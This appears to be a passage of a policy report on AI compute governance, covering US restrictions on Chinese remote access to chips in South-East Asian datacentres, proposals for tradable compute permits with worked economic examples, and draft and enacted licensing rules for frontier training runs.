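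After BIS restricted sales to China, South-East Asian countries rose up the list of chip importers. National Law Review describes datacentres built there to supply compute to Chinese customers. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly $100bn of datacentre investment in Malaysia since 2021. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs datacentres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8bn of Nvidia chips in two years. At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 120,000 chips, more than twice the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Malaysia by default.

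Export licensing clearly contributed to this boom, though nobody has shown how much. Singapore's limits on its own datacentres also pushed some building into Johor. American cloud companies built in the region too, for customers with no connection to China.

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is a popular statistic that exaggerates the effect. Nvidia's accounts have recorded revenue by where it sends the bill, and the company says that most products billed to Singapore go elsewhere. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that the share was almost 20% in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters in Singapore. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a more useful estimate from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, which calculated that remote access could provide a quarter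 of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Even if that estimate is right, the new rule could not remove the whole quarter, because BIS may grant licences and small rentals remain legal.

The Tech Portal reports that Chinese companies tried to reserve overseas capacity when they heard that a rule was coming. Fishery managers in Alaska saw a similar rush to qualify before they introduced quotas. The reward was smaller this time, because an existing contract gives an operator only 90 days rather than a permanent exemption.

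Datacentre shares in South-East Asia fell sharply the day after the announcement, but the evidence on construction is still mostly forecasts. Ming San Soong, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, expects the first delays to be in installing and switching on chips. He thinks construction would suffer only if tenants became less committed or postponed later phases. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* quotes another analyst who expects slower AI investment into 2027, especially in Malaysia and Thailand, while investors wait to learn how BIS will handle licences.

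If Soong is right, some finished datacentres will have no chips for a time. Licensing would then have created idle capacity without any contest for shares, because BIS changed the conditions after developers had started building.

### American cloud companies and everyone else

The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* expects a two-tier market in Singapore, where local operators need export licences and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. The exemption depends on nationality rather than size, so a small American cloud company can send chips to Singapore as freely as Microsoft can, while a large Singaporean one needs a licence. The Diffusion Rule's percentages, by contrast, would have helped big companies much more than small ones.

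The exemption's value depends on how quickly BIS decides. Even a few months' wait is expensive, according to estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A nearby American competitor would not have to wait, and customers who need compute soon might choose it for that reason alone, even at a somewhat higher rent.

The other half of the rule applies to American companies too. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to a Chinese developer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But the new rule does not cover datacentres in America, so some Chinese demand could move from Malaysian operators to American companies' datacentres at home. That would help American cloud companies and defeat part of the rule's purpose, so Washington may soon close the gap.

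The Gulf agreements also favoured American companies. The reported terms reserved four-fifths of the UAE's chips for them, and Microsoft had licences to export there before G42 got its own. American cloud companies were already the largest buyers, so they might have had just as large a share without licensing. But each scheme gave them better access than it gave local firms in the same countries.

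### Is the restriction worth its cost?

The security argument for the November rule is that banning chip sales to a developer achieves little if the developer can rent the same chips. The White House has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that several other leading Chinese developers had also used Blackwell chips for their latest models. His claim deserves some caution because he made it on social media, but it is consistent with what Chinese developers themselves have said about renting abroad. BIS's delay in acting is surprising to those who think Chinese access to this compute is dangerous.

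Nvidia lobbied against the rule and said that limits on remote access would hurt the United States. It has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument has some merit. A Chinese developer that rents American chips indirectly pays an American supplier and stays dependent on hardware that the US government can cut off. Losing access gives it a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint expects a severe shortage of compute for Chinese companies in the short term and more separation between the American and Chinese industries in the long term. Which effect matters more depends on how fast China can expand chip production and on whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the following ten.

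Importing countries object mainly to how the rule treats them. Singapore's government called the country a trusted business hub in a statement quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). It is asking Washington how its companies can get trusted access, which suggests that it wants an exception more than a repeal. Malaysia told its datacentres to comply. Neither country can easily refuse, because BIS will consider a country's own export controls when it decides applications. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

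Fedasiuk thinks the cost of compliance should be modest, because a datacentre ought to know who its customers are. That is reasonable for an operator with five large tenants, but less convincing for one that rents by the hour to thousands of customers and must now establish who ultimately controls each of them.

### Building under changing rules

Chips are installed last in a datacentre, so the export rule in force when construction ends matters more to an investor than the rule in force when it starts. An investor who approved a Malaysian campus in January 2025, expecting to open it two years later, would have started under a rule that limited unauthorised buyers in the whole country to a combined total of about 50,000 H100s. That limit was gone four months later. In March 2026 a draft rule would have tied very large orders to investment in the United States, but the Commerce Department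 withdrew it. By November 2026, when the building was nearly ready, the chips needed a licence.

BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. In November 2026 BIS said that this had always included chips in a datacentre where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the compute. It invited companies that had read the rule differently to report themselves. Operators had some excuse, because the agency had earlier advised that computing capacity was outside its rules. Investors can price in the risk of a stricter rule next year much more easily than they can plan for penalties on contracts that looked lawful when signed.

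People kept investing in Malaysia despite these changes, and some may have hurried because they expected restrictions. But some investors faced more risk than others. An American cloud company could expect reasonable access under both the Diffusion Rule and its replacement. A local operator with Chinese tenants went from a shared cap to almost free access, and then to case-by-case licences. Lenders will presumably charge the local operator more, which widens the gap between the two companies even if BIS eventually approves all of the operator's applications.

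The present rule may not last either. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over rented compute, but Congress has not passed it. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS can add to the list of five countries, and Congress is considering bills that would write chip controls into law and require location tracking. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Existing operators need their licences by 17 February, so they may have to apply before they know whether BIS will revise the terms.

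## How would tradable permits for compute work?

Tradable permits would guarantee developers a quantity of compute, which American export licences don't do. No government has issued such permits for AI. Three proposals from 2026 describe how a government might, but they would cap very different things, so an argument for one is sometimes an argument against another.

### Three proposals

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits to reduce AI's energy use and help small companies compete with large ones. The scheme covers only inference, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all compute would be too harsh on research. Each year, large companies would get free allowances for the power they use to run their models, and they could sell or save any they didn't need.

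Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes almost the reverse, a cap on training. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of what a model will be able to do to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would limit the total compute for those runs in each period. A developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

The third proposal comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Firms then need permits to add compute or robots, and the American government distributes most of the permit fees to its citizens. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's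 (2026) summary of an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

| | Bornstein and Bedi | Christoph | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | Power used for inference, relative to a benchmark | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Production of compute and robots |
| Who gets permits | Large companies, free, in proportion to their use | Developers, with auctions as a source of revenue | Firms that pay for them |
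| Reason for doing it this way | Companies might move abroad if they had to pay | Revenue can fund audits and infrastructure in poorer countries | Revenue supports people whose jobs AI has taken |

The Plan A scenario lets total production of robots and compute grow fourfold a year, but Rodriguez and Cox describe its countries as "capping growth at one doubling per year" through tradable compute permits. The two figures probably measure different things, since Rodriguez and Cox also use a doubling for the growth of the whole economy. Confusing them would lead to a large error about the cap, because over three years fourfold annual growth multiplies production by 64, while annual doubling multiplies it by eight.

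Both limits are loose by today's standards. In the scenario, the United States is allowed 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, over 300 times the world's stock in early 2026. Permits are still expensive, at around $200,000 per robot, because AI has made demand grow faster than the cap.

The dividend gives an idea of the sums involved. According to a news item on Webull, an investment platform, it starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches $1m by 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives $25,000 for 2033 and $1.6m for 2035. At $45,000 each, America's roughly 270 million adults would receive about $12 trillion a year. These numbers are unreliable, but with sums anywhere near this large, it matters a great deal whether a government sells permits or gives them away.

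### Does a free allowance reduce use?

Bornstein and Bedi's formula for company i's yearly allowance is

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

Oᵢ is the company's inference in FLOP. B is the benchmark, the power a reasonably efficient company needs per FLOP. Cᵢ is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise for a company that runs on clean power or lower for one that has broken the rules. If the company needs Eᵢ of power per FLOP, its allowance Aᵢ covers Fᵢ = Aᵢ/Eᵢ FLOP.

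Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI performs about 10²⁷ FLOP of inference a year. If a company performing 10²⁷ FLOP a year uses 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark, its allowance covers 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so it can sell a fifth of its permits. A company that uses more power per FLOP than the benchmark has to buy permits.

They offer a proof that the scheme reduces computation. A company uses x FLOP, and its model's error falls as x⁻ᵏ, so more compute always helps but by less and less. Each FLOP costs a. Without permits, the company maximises −x⁻ᵏ − ax, which gives

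x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits at a price of b per FLOP, using a FLOP also means giving up the chance to sell the permit for it. The full cost is then a + b, and the company chooses

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller for any positive b. If a, b and k are all 1, for instance, use falls from 1 to 0.71.

The algebra is right, but it treats the allowance Fᵢ as fixed, when under the formula a company that does more inference has a higher Oᵢ and gets more permits. If allowances followed current use exactly and Cᵢ were 1, each extra FLOP would use up one FLOP's worth of permits and earn B/Eᵢ of them, so its full cost would be a + b(1 − B/Eᵢ). A company that exactly matches the benchmark would do as much inference as it would with no scheme. The company that beats the benchmark by 20% would do about 15% more, with the same values of a, b and k. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU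 bases output on a two-year average, which would delay the reward for expanding but wouldn't remove it.

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would encourage companies to use less power per FLOP, which is a large part of what they want, but it wouldn't cap the total. That makes it closer to a credit programme than to cap-and-trade. Credit programmes, as they explain in distinguishing the two, reward anyone who beats a baseline and let total pollution grow with the industry.

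The proof also assumes that a company can buy or sell any number of permits at price b. If every company beats the benchmark, nobody needs to buy, so the price falls to zero. A regulator would have to keep tightening the benchmark to prevent this.

It is doubtful that small companies would benefit. Only companies above a certain level of use take part, so a university laboratory would probably have no permits to sell. An efficient participating company with a hundredth of OpenAI's inference would get about a hundredth as many permits. Large companies may also be the most efficient. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, a reduction that a start-up renting chips would struggle to match.

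### An equal split and an auction

Christoph's cap would fix the total amount of high-stakes training, so some developers would get permits and others would not. Suppose the cap allows 100 units a year. Three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each want 60 units. A unit is worth $5m to Ash, $3m to Birch and $2m to Cedar.

If the regulator splits the permits equally and forbids trade, each developer does 33⅓ units of training. The total value is 33⅓ × ($5m + $3m + $2m), or $333m.

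In an auction, the price settles at $3m a unit, because at any lower price Ash and Birch together would want 120 units, more than the 100 available. Ash gets 60, Birch gets the remaining 40 and Cedar gets none, so the total value of the training rises to $420m. The government collects $300m of this, Ash keeps $120m, and Birch pays exactly what the training is worth to it.

The regulator could reach the same result without an auction by splitting the permits equally and then allowing trade. Cedar would sell all its permits for $100m, which is more than the $67m it could make by using them. As long as trading is easy, the initial allocation determines who gets the money but has little effect on who does the training.

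The $420m measures what developers would pay, though, and society may value the training differently. Part of the $5m that Ash would earn from a unit may come from sales it takes from Birch. If only half of Ash's $5m is a real gain, society would do better to give Birch its 60 units first. Cedar's research might help everyone but earn it very little, and an auction would leave it with no training. A regulator could set aside some permits for such work, but it would then have to judge which research deserves them, which is the kind of judgement trading was supposed to avoid.

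### Weighting permits by risk

Now suppose that independent evaluators approve of Birch's safeguards, and Birch needs only half a permit for each unit. A permit is then worth $6m to Birch, more than to anyone else. Birch buys 30 permits for its 60 units and Ash buys 60. The last ten go to Cedar, and the price falls to $2m, which is what a permit is worth to Cedar.

Total training is now 130 units under a cap of 100, so risk weighting has loosened the physical cap by 30%. If Birch's training is half as dangerous as the others', total risk is no higher than before. If the evaluators are wrong and it is just as dangerous, risk has risen by 30% while the official figure hasn't changed. If all three developers earned the lower weight, 100 permits would cover 200 units. The developers want only 180, so permits would be worthless and the cap would not limit training.

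Christoph wants safety to become a cost that developers can reduce, and in this example the incentive is strong. Birch made nothing after paying for its permits before the evaluation, but makes $120m afterwards, so it would spend up to that amount on better safeguards, or on persuading the evaluators that its safeguards are better. Ash's 60 permits also cost $60m less, so it has little reason to complain if the evaluators are too generous to Birch.

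Christoph compares the idea to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and he accepts that such rules invite gaming. AI adds a timing problem, because a developer needs permits before a training run but evaluators can only test the model afterwards. The weight would therefore have to depend on the developer's earlier models and security practices, which may be a poor guide to a much more capable model.

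Refunding some permits after training might help. Bornstein and Bedi describe schemes in which a developer pays a deposit before training and gets part of it back if the model meets a standard. Similarly, Birch could hand over 60 permits at the start and recover 30 if the finished model passed its tests. If the regulator also wanted to limit the physical total, it would need a separate cap on unweighted compute.

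### Free permits and early building

Grandfathering is the simplest way to give permits away. Company i receives Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is its past use and γ is a fraction that the regulator lowers over time. The main danger is that companies build datacentres to qualify for permits, as in the earlier model of a contest for shares.

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar have 60 units of capacity each, and the regulator announces that next year it will divide 100 permits in proportion to capacity. One more unit would bring Ash about 0.37 of a permit, after allowing for the increase in total capacity. At $3m a permit, the incentive to build is about $1.1m per extra unit for each year that the allocation lasts. Birch and Cedar would receive fewer permits as a result, unless they also build.

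Basing the allocation on a past date would remove this reward. An auction also avoids the problem, because a firm with twice the datacentres has no better claim to a permit. But incumbents will fight an auction harder, since in this example it costs them $300m a year.

Bornstein and Bedi defend free allowances by arguing that companies would otherwise relocate to countries without a scheme. Free permits alone don't prevent this, because a company that receives permanent permits can sell them and leave. To keep the company in the country, the regulator has to tie the permits to continued operation. If companies get more permits for operating more, they have a reason to expand. The regulator can avoid rewarding growth, for example by giving a fixed amount to any company that stays, but then a company could keep a token datacentre open to collect it.

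Customers wouldn't necessarily benefit from free permits either. A developer that could sell a permit for $3m gives up $3m by using it, whether or not it paid for the permit. If customers are willing to pay higher prices, the developer will charge them as if it had bought the permit.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo suggests a simpler domestic rule with a similar weakness. Companies might have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. A company at the limit that wanted 10,000 more chips for research would have to install 50,000. If it had no customers for the other 40,000, it might run them at a loss or leave them idle, depending on how the regulator measured use.

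Plan A would have to divide compute between countries before firms bought permits. If shares were based on population, China would get four times as much compute as the United States. Basing them on existing chips would favour the United States, and both countries would want to install as many chips as possible before inspectors counted them.

### Hoarding and market power

Trade moves permits to the developer that will pay most, and that developer may want them in order to keep them from its rivals. Ash normally pays $180m for its 60 permits. By bidding slightly more than $3m each for all 100, it could shut out Birch and Cedar for about $300m and leave 40 permits unused. It would do this if a year without competition were worth more than the extra $120m. Training would then fall to 60 units, against a cap of 100.

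Robert Hahn analysed a different use of market power in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984). In his model, one large firm can influence the price of permits and many small ones can't. If the large firm starts with more permits than it would use in a competitive market, it sells too few, to keep the price up. If it starts with fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price down. There is no distortion only if it starts with exactly the number it would use in a competitive market. This qualifies the earlier claim that the initial allocation affects only who gets the money. It also makes grandfathering awkward, because a regulator would have to guess how much compute each of the largest developers would use in a competitive market.

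A limit on holdings would make hoarding harder. If nobody could hold more than 40 permits, Ash and Birch would buy 40 each and Cedar 20.

| Rule | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no trade | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | $333m |
| Auction | 60 | 40 | 0 | $420m |
| Auction, with half weight for Birch | 60 | 60 | 10 | $500m |
| Auction, but Ash hoards | 60 | 0 | 0 | $300m |
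| Auction, with at most 40 permits each | 40 | 40 | 20 | $360m |

The limit costs $60m compared with an honest auction but saves $60m compared with hoarding, so whether it is worth having depends on how likely hoarding is. A regulator shouldn't assume that hoarding is rare, because only a handful of companies can do the largest training runs, and five of them own most of the world's AI compute.

Permits could expire if unused, like grid connections with use-it-or-lose-it deadlines. This would deter some hoarding, but Ash could still run pointless training to use them up.

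### A market inside Google

Google has tried an experimental market for trading compute among its own teams, which Stokely, Winget and colleagues describe in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009). Engineering teams bid for quotas, which were bundles of computing resources for long-term use. A simulated auction raised the price of any resource for which demand exceeded supply, until the two matched. The starting prices depended on how busy each group of machines already was, so a team could pay less by moving to a less busy group.

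Many teams moved, which reduced both shortages and surpluses. Others paid large premiums to stay where they were, presumably because their software was expensive to adapt. The results were preliminary, but they show that engineers respond to prices for compute and that an auction can handle bundles of different resources.

Google's results are much weaker evidence about trade between rivals. A Google team has little to gain from keeping another Google team's product off the market, while a developer like Ash might gain a great deal from blocking Birch's. Google's managers could see how every team used its machines, and they could change the rules or overrule the result. Competing developers would keep their plans secret, and even a bid could reveal that a large training run was about to start. The experiment also only placed work on machines that Google already owned, and nobody there was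 trying to evade a legal limit on total compute.

### Saving permits for later

Carbon schemes often let companies bank unused permits. This makes sense for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does about the same damage whether a factory emits it this year or next. Banking also steadies the price, since companies save permits when they are cheap and use them when they are expensive.

A cap on training has a different purpose if the danger comes from single very large runs. Suppose that for three years Ash needs only 40 of its 60 annual permits and saves the rest. In the fourth year it could do 120 units of training, twice as much as without banking. Its total over four years would be within the rules, but it could do the kind of run the cap was meant to control. Better algorithms would make this worse, because a unit of compute will probably do more in the fourth year than in the first.

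Bornstein and Bedi allow banking, which means saving unused permits for later. This does little harm in their scheme, which covers the energy used by inference. Under Christoph's cap, however, a regulator would do better to let permits expire within a year or two, or to limit how many a developer may use at once.

### Price limits

A regulator that issues a fixed number of permits knows how much compute developers will use but not what it will cost them. If it taxes compute instead, it knows the cost but not the quantity. Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose the regulator has to set its rule before it knows how valuable compute will be. In the simplest version of his model, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

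σ² × (v − h) / (2v²)

Here v is how fast the value of an extra unit of compute falls as use grows, h is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating the value. A tax is better if v is larger than h, and a cap is better if h is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better.

Carbon emissions from inference do roughly the same harm per tonne whatever a company's total, so h is close to zero. Weitzman's result therefore favours a tax for Bornstein and Bedi's environmental aim. They object that an electricity tax would drive companies abroad and penalise datacentres that use clean power. The second objection is sound, but a tax on emissions would avoid it. A cap makes more sense for dangerous training runs if the harm rises steeply beyond some point. People disagree about whether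 such a point exists and where it might be, so the formula can't determine whether a cap is better for those runs.

Many permit schemes combine a cap with a set price. Under a price ceiling, the regulator sells extra permits at a set price to anyone who wants them. If the ceiling were $4m per unit and a new discovery made a unit worth $4.5m to Birch, both Ash and Birch would get their 60 units, and the regulator would sell 20 permits beyond the cap of 100. The ceiling protects developers against a sudden price rise, but a regulator can't offer one if it believes training beyond 100 units is catastrophic.

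A price floor has the opposite effect. In the risk-weighting example, the price fell to $2m. With a floor of $2.5m, Cedar would buy nothing, ten permits would go unsold, and total training would be 120 units instead of 130. The floor reverses part of the loosening before the regulator has decided whether the evaluators were too generous.

### Too many permits in Europe

The EU started the world's largest carbon market in 2005 and gave companies more permits than they needed. Permits were trading at about €30 in April 2006, when the first reliable emissions figures revealed the surplus. By the end of 2007 they were almost worthless, partly because companies couldn't carry them over into the next period. Regulators later tightened the cap and the market recovered. Christoph reports that covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47%, though permits weren't the only cause, since governments also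 subsidised renewable power and the 2008 financial crisis cut industrial output.

The right number of permits would be much harder to forecast for AI compute than for emissions. Europe's emissions usually change by a few per cent a year, whereas China's AI capacity grew by 146% in the year to September 2026. Suppose a regulator expects demand for compute to keep growing at that rate and sets the cap for three years' time at almost 15 times present demand. If demand only doubled each year, it would reach eight times its present level. Developers would need only slightly more than half of the permits, and the price would collapse as it did in Europe. If the regulator instead expected demand to double each year and it grew by 146%, developers would get about half of the compute they wanted.

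Annual caps and a price floor would each reduce these errors. Annual caps would make datacentres harder to plan, though, because developers want to know their allowance several years ahead. One compromise is to make each permit a percentage of the cap, as British Columbia did for halibut. Developers would know their share but not the exact amount, and the regulator could correct the cap without buying permits back.

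### Counting compute and catching cheats

Christoph argues that compute is easier to regulate than a model's abilities, because cloud providers already record and bill it by the GPU-hour. This argument holds for GPU-hours but is weaker for FLOP, because utilisation varies between developers. Permits for GPU-hours would be easy to check but would let total FLOP rise as developers learned to use their chips better. Permits for FLOP would need reliable data on utilisation, which only the developer and perhaps its cloud provider have.

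A scheme that covers only one use of compute needs further checks. Under Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference, a company could shift chips to training without using any allowances. Christoph's cap on high-stakes training would give developers a reason to split up runs or describe them as something else, which he lists among the main difficulties.

He would rely on random audits, with penalties that rise for repeated offences. The penalties would have to be very large. Suppose Ash hides 20 units of training and saves $60m in permits. If an audit has a one-in-ten chance of detecting this, the fine must exceed $600m to make cheating unprofitable. If the permit price doubled, the fine would have to double too. Better monitoring would allow smaller fines. If the chance of detection were one in two, the fine would only have to exceed $120m.

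Plan A depends on monitoring hardware. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large datacentres that countries could declare to each other, and that the hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new datacentre. Astral Codex Ten says that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. These figures come from people who want the plan to succeed, but a gigawatt datacentre does seem hard to hide.

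Consumer hardware could weaken the cap more gradually. If the price of permits makes datacentre chips expensive, firms have a reason to train on chips made for home computers. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would act if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could require permits for consumer chips, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or require permits only for chips without the new design.

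### When algorithms need less compute

Even a cap that nobody evades will allow more capable AI every year if developers keep finding better methods. Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute, and the compute needed for a given ability halves each year. After three years, 100 units will achieve what 800 would achieve now, so the regulator would have to cut the cap to 12.5 units to keep abilities where they are. A developer that had paid for permanent permits would see this as confiscation, though the loss would be spread evenly if each permit were for a percentage of the cap.

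Permits could themselves speed up improvements in training efficiency, because the more compute costs, the more a developer saves by using less. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained strong models cheaply while US export rules limited its access to chips. They count this as a success because they want efficiency. For Christoph or Plan A, the same response would weaken the cap. DeepSeek is only one company, and it would have wanted cheaper training anyway, so its example doesn't show how strong the effect is.

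Plan A tries to slow the improvement of algorithms as well as the growth of compute. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that it doesn't go far enough, because researchers could still publish a method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, and controlling large datacentres would then no longer help. Another thought this unlikely, saying that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. A third would let research continue but restrict the supply of chips much more tightly, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

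None of them showed a calculation for the 90% figure, but it affects how permits should be designed. If it is roughly right, a tight cap also slows the discovery of better algorithms, so the regulator can lower the cap gradually. If most improvements come from ideas that need little compute, the regulator would have to cut the cap quickly and repeatedly, and few developers would pay much for a permit that might cover half as much training the following year.

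## Would licences for large training runs favour the largest developers?

Under a licensing system, large training runs would be illegal without the government's permission. Unlike a tradable permit, a licence would not guarantee its holder any particular amount of compute, and a government could issue one to every developer that met its safety standards. Critics fear that only the largest developers could get one. Neither the United States nor the EU requires such a licence, so the evidence has to come from draft rules, the cost of training, and industries where governments have licensed capacity for decades.

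### From application to appeal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines how a government could move gradually towards licensing. At first, a developer planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP would only have to notify the government. Later it would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe, similar to those written by operators of nuclear power plants. The developer would describe what it expects the model to be able to do, and how it will test the model and protect it from theft. Eventually, each run might need a regulator's approval before it began, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do.

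Belfield suggests enforcing licensing through the supply of chips. A developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run, so the licence to train would also control access to the hardware.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that expired two weeks after its introduction, covered the release of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, not their training. It would have given a Commerce Department official 90 days to review a model. If the official banned its release, the developer would have received an explanation and could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each of which could have taken another 90 days.

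That procedure would be harder to apply to training because, as with risk-weighted permits, the regulator would have to decide before there was a model to test.

A licence could also impose conditions during the run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a draft treaty in which monitors could pause an approved run. They would probably also check that the developer used only algorithms that existed before the treaty. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely.)

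A licence for one run would expire when the run ended, but the regulator would need a rule for further training of the same model. A licence for a developer would need renewing, perhaps after an annual audit.

### Reporting, approval and prohibition

People often use "licensing" loosely for rules that have quite different effects on a new developer.

| Rule | What happens before training | What can stop the run | Main burden on a new developer |
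|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The developer notifies the regulator or publishes a safety plan | Usually nothing | Staff and audits |
| Approval of each run | The developer applies and waits | A refusal | A wait before every large run |
| Approval of the developer | The developer applies once and renews | Loss of the licence | Proving itself without a track record |
| Prohibition above a limit | No application is possible | The law itself | No lawful way to match larger models |

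MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. The limits are low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

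These limits would affect far more developers than just the largest. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around $1m, which many start-ups could afford. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour for an H100, a 10²² FLOP run would cost only about $19,000. Hobbyists are unlikely to train at that scale by accident, but a university group might well want to.

The draft lets people keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Today's leading developers could therefore keep selling models that no newcomer could lawfully train from scratch. A newcomer might adapt a published model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, within the 10²³ FLOP limit, but it would still be behind developers whose best models are private. The ban would stop the leaders from extending their advantage, but of the four types of rule, it most strongly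 protects the models they already have.

### What the law requires now

Developers of models that meet the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold have duties that include notifying the European Commission and assessing serious risks, but they do not need permission to train. The Commission can later restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

American federal law requires less. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

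Some states have gone further. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds similar requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, including published safety plans and incident reports. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) adds that Illinois was the first to require annual independent audits. All three let developers start training without approval.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create similar duties nationally. These duties would depend on the size of both the training run and the company, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

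| Type of developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency report for each new model; reports of serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50m and has spent at least $1bn on AI development | Published safety framework; annual audit; registration |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5bn and has spent at least $10bn on AI development | Continuing assessment by an outside verifier |

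The size tests cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies, so a large developer could not avoid them by training through a small subsidiary. The FLOP count includes compute used in any later substantial modification of the model.

The Commerce Department would license the verifiers rather than the training runs, but it could suspend a model's development if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Under a training licence, the developer would instead have to show that the run was safe before starting it.

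Other lawmakers have proposed similar emergency powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a forthcoming bill with safety frameworks, incident reports and authority to stop dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

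Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 is one of two that come closer to licensing. It would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (CongressDocket). Violators would pay at least $1m a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill text on congress.wiki also calls for a plan that would recommend licensing requirements, but a later Congress would decide whether to adopt them.

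*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. It would pause advanced AI development until a new agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

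Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but Trump, who has resisted federal oversight of AI, remains president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their own successors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until safeguards exist. None of these bills sets out a permanent licence for each training run.

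### Would the paperwork keep small firms out?

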